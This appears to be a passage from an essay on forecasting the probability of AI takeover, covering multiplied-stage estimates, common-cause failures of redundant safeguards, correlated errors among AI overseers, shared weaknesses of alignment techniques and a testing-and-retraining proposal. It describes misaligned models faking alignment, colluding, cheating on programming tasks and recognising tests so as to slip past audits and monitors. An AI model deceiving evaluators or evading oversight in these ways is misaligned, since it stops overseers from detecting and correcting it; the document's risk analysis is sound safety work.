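| Pessimist | 90% | 66% |

The moderate optimist thinks alignment is as likely to fail as to succeed, but puts the chance of doom at 6 per cent because three other things could prevent it. The "cultural plateau fan" places most hope in a ban on the research and gives alignment an 80 per cent chance of failing. The pessimist's estimate of the chance that each safeguard fails is nine times the strong optimist's, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the chance of doom is at least 5 per cent.

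Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected to treating the problem as one of avoiding a catastrophe. He would instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which aligned systems are well established and there is almost no chance that anyone will build a dangerous misaligned one. He compares this state to the win conditions that players of strategy board games often think about, which are positions from which they would be confident of winning.

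Lifland expects forecasts to depend on whether people list what must go right or what must go wrong, although in principle the choice shouldn't matter. In Lifland's view, people who list steps to disaster tend to imagine one AI, or one group of AIs, and underestimate how many developers could make the fatal mistake. If safety requires every developer to avoid that mistake, some steps to disaster may deserve probabilities close to 100 per cent, which people are reluctant to give because such numbers seem overconfident. Lifland kept Carlsmith's six steps but raised the probabilities of four of them, and got a 30 per cent probability of disaster.

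Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would also mean considering misuse, unrelated disasters and mediocre futures. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humans. Lifland answered that a forecaster can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without requiring them to be ideal.

Lifland's criticism applies more strongly to doom than to *p*, because *p* covers only one attempt. But a low *p* is much less reassuring if many developers make attempts. If ten attempts each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 65 per cent.

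### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to making an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability. One of his two examples was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver thought Trump was very unlikely to get through them all, but Trump did. The other example came from Jeff Kaufman (2016), whose *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation at length.

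Yudkowsky considers multiplying unconditional probabilities the worst error. Each stage's probability should be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. Anyone who had watched Trump win the first four stages would have concluded that they had misjudged the race, and would have expected him to do well in the last two. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule have trouble following it, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than experiencing one. With AI, one stage might be a misaligned system passing every test. That would suggest that the tests were poor or the system was good at deceiving people, and either would make the next safeguard less likely to work.

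Another error comes from people's reluctance to use extreme values. As Soares explains in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage something like 50 per cent, and the product of *n* stages is then 1 in 2ⁿ. This is 12.5 per cent for three stages and about 1.6 per cent for six, so anyone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can add stages. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it came mostly from the method.

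Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried the argument again with three steps, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. The match is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he says he tried to make the two versions consistent. He also wrote positive versions, which list ways humanity could be fine and put the chance that it will be at about 95 per cent. Soares points out that these are the same argument in negated form, since any one of the listed ways is enough for humanity to survive. The positive versions may help readers who instinctively give low probabilities to frightening claims, but they do not test whether disaster requires so many steps.

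The remaining error is to neglect other routes to disaster, which may not need every stage on the list. Carlsmith acknowledges that somebody might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, while Soares expects them to matter more. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give no probabilities in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they make the same point about prevention. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but people must still check the other pathways and any weaknesses the pathways share. For example, humanity could permanently lose control by gradually handing decisions to AI, without the sudden disaster that most lists include.

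### The case for multiplying

None of this makes the multiplication itself wrong. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

and the same pattern continues for any number of events. If the result is too low, either the probabilities are wrong or the outcome can happen without all of the events. One commenter gave the example of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones is one in three. Someone who multiplied one third by itself a hundred times would get practically zero, because they would have forgotten that the first bean reveals the colour of the rest.

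People also make mistakes when they don't multiply probabilities. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. Some analysts estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second event can't happen without the first. A detailed story about an AI takeover may likewise seem more plausible because of its details, and dividing it into steps helps to correct this. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can obscure how many things have to happen.

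Kaufman defends both the method and his own use of it. He had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive someone who was frozen after death, by multiplying the probabilities of the things that must go right. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that the only alternative route he considered remotely realistic had less than a 0.1 per cent chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had set the probability at which he would sign up. He concedes that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures, which together came to 75 per cent, and that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough.

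He also observes that two bad examples are weak evidence of how well a method usually works. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete every step to a purchase, and according to Kaufman these estimates are much better than guessing the total directly. This is a fair defence of multiplying, but businesses can measure how many customers get past each step. Nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so mistakes in the individual estimates are likely to go uncorrected.

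People can say they are using conditional probabilities and still estimate them badly. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog defended a five-stage estimate of doom by saying that each stage assumed the failure of the others. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, objected because the blogger had also appealed to the outside view at each stage. Harms imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and who gives every year 99 per cent because that seems modest for a year they know nothing about. Those estimates imply a 63 per cent chance of doom over the century. But if humanity had already lived alongside superintelligence for 67 years, the next year should look much safer than the first. An outside view, such as the failure rate of new rockets, is therefore best used once, as a starting rate for the whole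 attempt.

### The same error in reverse

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by listing many requirements for success and giving each too low a probability. Suppose that 24 things change when AI becomes able to take over, and that developers have a 95 per cent chance of handling each one. If the changes are independent, the chance of success is 29 per cent. To get 90 per cent, developers would need a 99.6 per cent chance of handling each, which sounds absurdly confident. But if one training method dealt with most of the changes, 90 per cent might be reasonable. Before image generators existed, someone could have argued in the same way that no program would ever learn to draw hands, birds and pleasing compositions all at once. Developers solved these problems with the same general kind of training, although they had many tries and their failures killed nobody.

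This mistake is harder to notice because pessimists often call the case for doom "disjunctive" without giving any numbers. When they give numbers, they may add up risks that overlap. Five independent ways to fail, each with a 20 per cent chance, add up to 100 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens is 67 per cent. Kaufman suggests checking that the separate probabilities are consistent with the overall one. Someone who puts war with Russia, war with China and any war at all at 50 per cent each is consistent only if they think the two wars would always happen together.

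Pessimists can also treat something helpful as though it were essential. To show Carlsmith what a conjunctive argument about survival looks like, Soares wrote that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture handles alignment competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three. If humanity were certain to survive with all three but also had a 30 per cent chance if any were missing, its overall chance would be about 46 per cent, or about twice as high.

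### Writing both lists

Soares recommends reconciling a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival. A forecaster can list everything that must go wrong for an event to turn out badly and everything that must go right for the same event to turn out well. Each item gets a probability that assumes the earlier items on its list have happened. The lists for *p* should leave out whether anybody makes an attempt and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over.

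If one solution would satisfy several requirements, they should be listed as a single item. Soares lists three ways a team could let its technology or insights reach others, and good secrecy might prevent them all. If the team has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, counting them separately reduces the chance of success to 73 per cent, while counting them as one requirement reduces it only to 90 per cent.

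The probability of failure from one list should then equal one minus the probability of success from the other, or at least one list contains a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster lists three requirements for success: developers must choose a safe objective (90 per cent), the AI must adopt it (70 per cent), and the AI must keep it after becoming able to take over (80 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 50 per cent chance of success, so *p* is also about 50 per cent. The same forecaster lists three requirements for failure: training must produce an AI that would take over (50 per cent), tests must miss this (60 per cent), and nothing else must lead developers to fix it in time (80 per cent). Multiplying these gives a *p* of 24 per cent.

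Both lists are incomplete. The success list leaves out the chance that developers find and repair an AI that training got wrong. The failure list leaves out the case in which tests reveal the problem but developers cannot fix it or go ahead anyway. If that happens half the time when tests reveal a problem, it adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points, to the 24 per cent. Under the same assumptions, developers repair 32 per cent of the AIs that training gets wrong, which raises the chance of success on the first list from 50 to 66 per cent. Both lists then give a *p* of 34 per cent.

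## Allowing for parts that fail together

Ten requirements with a 90 per cent chance each give a 35 per cent chance of success only if they are independent. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. If developers either met all ten requirements or missed all ten, the chance of success would be 90 per cent, and *p* would fall from 65 to 10 per cent without any change in the estimates for the individual requirements.

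The same assumption can also make failure look too unlikely. Suppose developers have three safeguards, any one of which would stop a misaligned AI, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the safeguards are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. If they always fail together, all three fail one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

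So a tendency to fail together raises the chance of success when every requirement must be met, and lowers it when one working safeguard is enough. In both cases, the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer attempts. This helps with requirements because one missed requirement already ruins an attempt, and missing nine more does no further harm. It hurts with safeguards because they are more likely to all fail in the same attempt. Real plans contain both, so EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications.

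### The common-cause model

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have the same problem, because a reactor has several pumps and generators that can do the same job. In 1998 the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven backup water pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. A motor fault would have left the turbine-driven pumps working, but both kinds used similar packing. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

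The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes in its handbook for risk analysts, NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). Let *q* be the probability that one safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard in the group. For *n* safeguards,

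P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ + β*q*

The first term is the chance that the safeguards all fail for separate reasons, and the second is the chance that a common cause makes them all fail. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, the result is 0.09³ + 0.01, or about 1.1 per cent. That is about eleven times the 0.1 per cent expected if the failures were independent. Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps, because the second term doesn't depend on how many there are. With ten, the chance that all of them fail is still 1 per cent.

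The same model works for a list of requirements:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Developers meet all ten requirements | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 39% | 1.1% |
| Half | 57% | 5.0% |
| All | 90% | 10% |

A small common cause of failure is enough to cast doubt on a stack of safeguards, but it does far less to weaken the argument that a plan with many requirements will probably fail. An optimist who dismisses a list like Soares's because its requirements are correlated therefore needs the correlation to be strong.

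The beta-factor model leaves out causes that disable only some of the group. NRC analysts normally use a more detailed model that includes these, but the handbook accepts the beta-factor model where information about common causes is scarce. For reactors, analysts can estimate the shared fraction from records of past failures. Nobody has such records for safeguards on an AI that could take over, so the one tenth above is only an illustration.

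### Separate work, shared mistakes

Software engineers tried to make failures independent with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting one another and a computer takes the majority answer. The method's reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and checked their outputs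 against those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

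Diverse backgrounds did not prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If so, testing AI safeguards could make their remaining failures rarer but more correlated.

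Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Later experiments replicated the result, according to Shape of Code, although the proportion of shared faults varied. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued more generally that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence where the required reliability is extremely high, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

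In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs then failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different systems in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

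Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among every possible trio of programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. No trio failed more than 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a trio 419, so voting hardly reduced the failures that many programs shared, as the beta-factor model would predict.

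*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports similar results from a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

AI models also make the same mistakes outside programming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 91 per cent.

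Most safeguards face an easier test than a majority vote, because developers can stop as soon as any one check raises an alarm. The more relevant result for safeguards is that all fifteen models were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the legal questions. If their errors had been independent, all fifteen would have been wrong on only about one question in a million, even if each model had been wrong 40 per cent of the time.

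This correlation seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it was substantially higher among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warned that this is happening as people begin to rely on AI to oversee AI. These experiments measured ordinary errors on questions with known answers, so they do not show that misaligned models would share bad motives. They are better evidence that AI overseers might all overlook the same thing.

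### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai ask this question directly. They compare seven ways of aligning an AI:

| Technique | What developers do |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Train the AI to give answers that people rate highly |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Let another AI do the rating, using principles that people wrote |
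| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong AI on a weaker supervisor's judgements, in the hope that it will surpass the supervisor |
| Debate | Have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and reward the winner |
| Representation engineering | Find the patterns inside the AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them |
| Scientist AI | Build an AI that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own |
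| Iterated amplification | Have a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the combined work |

They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers might be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. AI might become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AIs might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely. Judging an answer might be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, a model might behave well in training but apply the wrong lesson in new situations.

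The first three techniques in the table share almost all of their weaknesses. Each takes a model that has learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text and adjusts it using a judge's assessment of its answers. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad, or the model is only pretending to be aligned, all three could fail. The main difference is that RLHF has no second AI for the model to collude with. The three are also the cheapest techniques, so companies are likely to rely on them.

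Debate and representation engineering complement each other. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, but it fails if the debaters collude or the judge can't follow them. Representation engineering needs neither honest debaters nor a capable judge, but a model that learned early to deceive might escape detection. The only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both methods is that a model might carry the wrong lesson from training into new situations. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid more of the shared weaknesses, but they have much larger drawbacks, because either the resulting AI would be less capable or people would have to do so much of the work.

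Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the first three techniques is very risky, and that research should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. For example, if one safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time and we add an independent one that fails 30 per cent of the time, both fail together 3 per cent of the time. If the added safeguard instead fails only 10 per cent of the time but shares half of its failures with the first, both fail together about 5 per cent of the time.

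Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each technique from the existing literature and ran no experiments. Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together, because each has only some chance of failing when the condition holds. Their comparison therefore cannot give a value for β, but it makes a value near zero hard to defend for the techniques companies use most.

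All the techniques except Scientist AI depend on how models generalise from alignment training. A forecaster can treat a shared condition like this as a separate question and estimate everything else under each answer. Suppose there is an even chance that models generalise well, and that developers have a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of ten requirements if models do and an 81 per cent chance if they do not. The average chance of meeting each requirement is still 90 per cent. The chance of meeting all ten is 90 per cent in the good case and 12 per cent in the bad one, or 51 per cent overall, compared with 35 per cent if the requirements were independent. With three safeguards that each fail 1 per cent of the time in the good case and 19 per cent in the bad one, the chance that all three fail is 0.34 per cent, almost all of it from the bad case, compared with 0.1 per cent if they failed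 independently.

### Many chances to catch a bad model

Dung and Mai left out tests and monitoring, the main safeguards in Anthropic's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers*. The proposal argues that developers may not solve alignment in time, or know whether any particular attempt has worked, but that they can still catch a misaligned model and try again.

Developers would train a model in the usual way and audit it at several points with many methods at once. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They would deploy the model only when the warning signs had stopped, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. Anthropic gives a small example from the development of Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the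 training.

The checks include examining the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, prompting the model outside its usual role as an assistant, reading its written reasoning and monitoring it in use. According to the proposal, no single check is reliable enough alone, but about half a dozen "largely-independent" checks should catch any dangerous misalignment in AI at roughly the level of a human expert. Suppose each of six checks misses a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, all six miss it 0.07 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that makes all six fail together, the figure is about 3 per cent, roughly forty times as high.

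One possible common cause of failure is that the model recognises when developers are testing it. This could defeat both the attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the prompts outside its usual role, because developers set up the situations in both. Examining the model's internal workings is less vulnerable, since it might reveal that the model had recognised the test. Monitoring in real use doesn't depend on fooling the model, but if the model could already take over, a warning at that stage might come too late. Against a model that recognises tests, six checks might protect no better than two or three independent ones. Anthropic replies that recognising tests wouldn't be enough, because the model would also have to keep any sign of its intentions out of its written reasoning and internal workings.

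The developers could also cause the checks to fail together. They might have the wrong idea of what misalignment looks like and design every check around it, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in geometry. They might use closely related AI models to run several of the checks. According to the proposal, many warning signs will be ambiguous and the response will depend partly on what competitors are doing, so a company in a hurry could explain away the results of all six checks.

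How much retrying helps depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose that each round of training has a 30 per cent chance of producing a dangerous model, that the checks together miss 10 per cent of dangerous models and pass every safe one, and that developers retrain until a model passes. The deployed model then has a 0.03 / (0.70 + 0.03), or about 4 per cent, chance of being dangerous. If each round had a 90 per cent chance of producing a dangerous model, that figure would be 47 per cent. In both cases, the checks make the odds of deploying a safe model ten times higher.

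This calculation assumes that the checks work as well on the twentieth model as on the first. The proposal warns that they may not, because repeatedly changing the training until a model passes can select for misaligned models that the checks miss. Anthropic thinks developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if they had excellent versions of all the checks, but a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three checks and bad luck.

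Developers can look for common causes of failure before those failures do harm. Under the proposal, researchers who know all the checks would deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past the whole set. If the model gets through, the checks need improving, but if it is caught, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

The proposal is meant for early systems about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects the proposal's assumptions to start failing for substantially superhuman AI, and hopes that the earlier systems will have helped find better methods by then. The case for a low failure rate therefore applies mainly to the first AIs that people trust with safety research, and much less to the superintelligence those AIs might help build.

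## Allowing for problems nobody has thought of

The checks in Anthropic's proposal test for kinds of misalignment that researchers have already imagined. Lists of requirements and failures likewise include only what someone has already identified, and leaving a possibility out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. *Unknown unknowns* are the ways of failing, or of being saved, that forecasters have not thought of.

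Ignoring unforeseen failures hardly matters for a familiar machine, because years of accidents have shown engineers what to list, but a new kind of machine has no such record. If the listed failures have a combined probability of 5 per cent, and there is an independent 10 per cent chance of a failure nobody listed, the total probability of failure is 14.5 per cent. About two thirds of that comes from unlisted failures.

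### The risk of flying the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is an unusually good case to study because people estimated its risk before the accidents, and NASA worked out thirty years later what the risk had really been.

In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

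NASA had evidence against the managers' figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might lower the rate to slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

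The managers also had little analysis of their own to set against the count. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, early risk estimates for the Apollo programme were so high that NASA stopped making them to avoid worrying the public, and it avoided them again when designing the Shuttle. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

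The Shuttle's early flights were much more dangerous than its overall record suggests. NASA lost two of 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, which is about 1 in 68 and roughly what the engineers had estimated. According to a newspaper report relayed by Pearlman (2011), an internal NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) similarly reassessed the risk using everything NASA had learned since. Orr (2015) reports its figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by early 2011. The engineers' estimate was therefore about ten times too low when they made it, and the managers' about ten thousand times too low.

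The reassessment may be somewhat too high. If the risk really was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. Either NASA was lucky or the early flights were a little safer than it now thinks. One loss in 25 flights is still four times the engineers' rate, although a single accident is weak evidence.

Those 24 successful flights could not have shown who was right. At a risk of 1 in 100, a run of 24 successes has a 79 per cent chance, and at 1 in 100,000 it is nearly certain. But officials used earlier successes as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. A test ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed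 the rings to erode at all. The erosion showed that nobody understood the joint, so the damage could go deeper next time.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed little over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mostly after NASA had learned the main dangers from an accident or another significant event. This is evidence against expecting a long run of harmless AI systems to reveal the remaining problems. NASA could redesign the Shuttle after Challenger and make it much safer, but nobody could redesign anything after a failed critical attempt.

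### NASA's margin for surprises

Engineers routinely add a margin to estimates of cost and weight. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose doing the same for estimates of risk. A risk is *unknown* if nobody has thought of it, and *underappreciated* if people have thought of it but don't understand how likely it is.

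For the Shuttle, they estimated roughly what a thorough analysis would have found at the time by taking the reassessed risk and removing what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The real risk was about five times this estimate just before Challenger's last flight and about three times before the 87th flight. They class both accidents as underappreciated risks. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Both dangers were on the list with probabilities that were far too low, so thinking of more dangers would not have been enough to correct NASA's estimate.

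Nuclear reactors show a similar gap. The first detailed study of their risks predicted one melted core every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Only Fukushima came from a kind of risk the study had covered. At Three Mile Island the control room's instruments did not show operators what was wrong, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions analysts had not considered.

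On early rocket flights, the ratio of total to known risk was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya, which engineers developed in a great hurry, about three for the American Atlas, and about one for the Delta. Delta's designers had started from the Thor rocket, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Those failures had already revealed the unexpected problems, and the designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

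From these cases, Benjamin and colleagues suggest how much to add to the known risk of a system before its first use:

| Conditions | Amount to add | Total if the known risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or equivalent, and the risk has levelled off | Nothing | 1% |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | The known risk again | 2% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes first | Twice the known risk | 3% |
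| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | Four times the known risk | 5% |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety clearly comes second | Up to nine times the known risk | Up to 10% |

They think four times the known risk is typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. They do not mean the table as a rule for every case, and most of their data come from spaceflight. Nobody had analysed the older rockets' risk before launch, so they estimated the "known" risk from later failure rates. This method treats nearly every extra early failure as a surprise, although engineers may have expected some of them.

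AI companies are in a race and use a technology that nobody understands well, so they would belong in one of the last two rows. A known risk of 1 per cent would become 5 to 10 per cent, and one of 5 per cent would become 25 to 50 per cent. This method doesn't work for larger estimates, because five times the 34 per cent that came from reconciling two invented lists would be 170 per cent. A forecaster could instead treat the margin as four more independent dangers, each as large as the known one, which gives 1 − 0.66⁵, or 87 per cent, or multiply the odds of failure by five, which gives 72 per cent. The two alternatives agree almost exactly for a known risk of 1 per cent, but NASA's data give no reason to prefer either for a large one.

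The margin is also valid only if the known risk comes from a thorough analysis that is consistent with long experience of similar systems, and no estimate of *p* meets that condition. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Challenger and AI differ only in degree, since the Shuttle's engineers had no large trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough and disputed judgements. This is a good reason to make an estimate anyway, but the engineers had the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and no similar record exists for AI able to take over. NASA's experience is better used as a reason to distrust a low total from a list than as an exact multiplier.

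The margin should not be added to a starting rate taken from the first flights of new rockets, because that rate already includes the failures that surprised their builders. In 1982, for example, a firm relying on engineering judgement put the Shuttle's risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another firm made more use of past failures and estimated about 1 in 35, which was much closer to the actual rate.

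Feynman similarly used past surprises to estimate future ones. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Engineers seemed to have solved many of the problems, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on each flight, so that is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved. NASA's management put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000.

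AI developers could likewise count how often a new model has a serious fault that nobody predicted. Those models would all be too weak to take over, so the count would measure how often surprises occur but not how often one would be fatal.

### When the argument may be wrong

A forecaster may also have the whole argument wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The full probability is

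P(failure) = P(failure, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(failure, given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point with an election model that gives the incumbent a one in a billion chance of losing. Most of the incumbent's actual chance of losing comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

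With AI, the chance of a flaw is much larger. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a *p* of 5 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 50 per cent chance of failure if it is:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14

So *p* is 14 per cent. Now suppose a pessimist's argument gives 99 per cent. The chance of a flaw is the same, and the chance of failure if there is one is 40 per cent:

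0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.872

This lowers *p* to about 87 per cent and makes success almost thirteen times as likely as the pessimist's argument alone would suggest.

The formula also limits how extreme an estimate can be. Anyone who accepts a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 50 per cent chance of failure if it is, must put *p* between 10 and 90 per cent, however good the argument is otherwise. A forecaster who keeps the 50 per cent figure but puts *p* at 1 per cent must think the chance of a flaw is below 2 per cent. A pessimist who accepts a 20 per cent chance of a flaw can keep *p* above 95 per cent only by thinking that the attempt would have more than a 75 per cent chance of failing even if the argument for failure were wrong.

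A 20 per cent chance of a flaw seems modest for an argument about superhuman AI, because the argument relies on ideas that nobody has been able to test on such a system. Even papers that use established methods contain errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, though mostly from rounding and copying.

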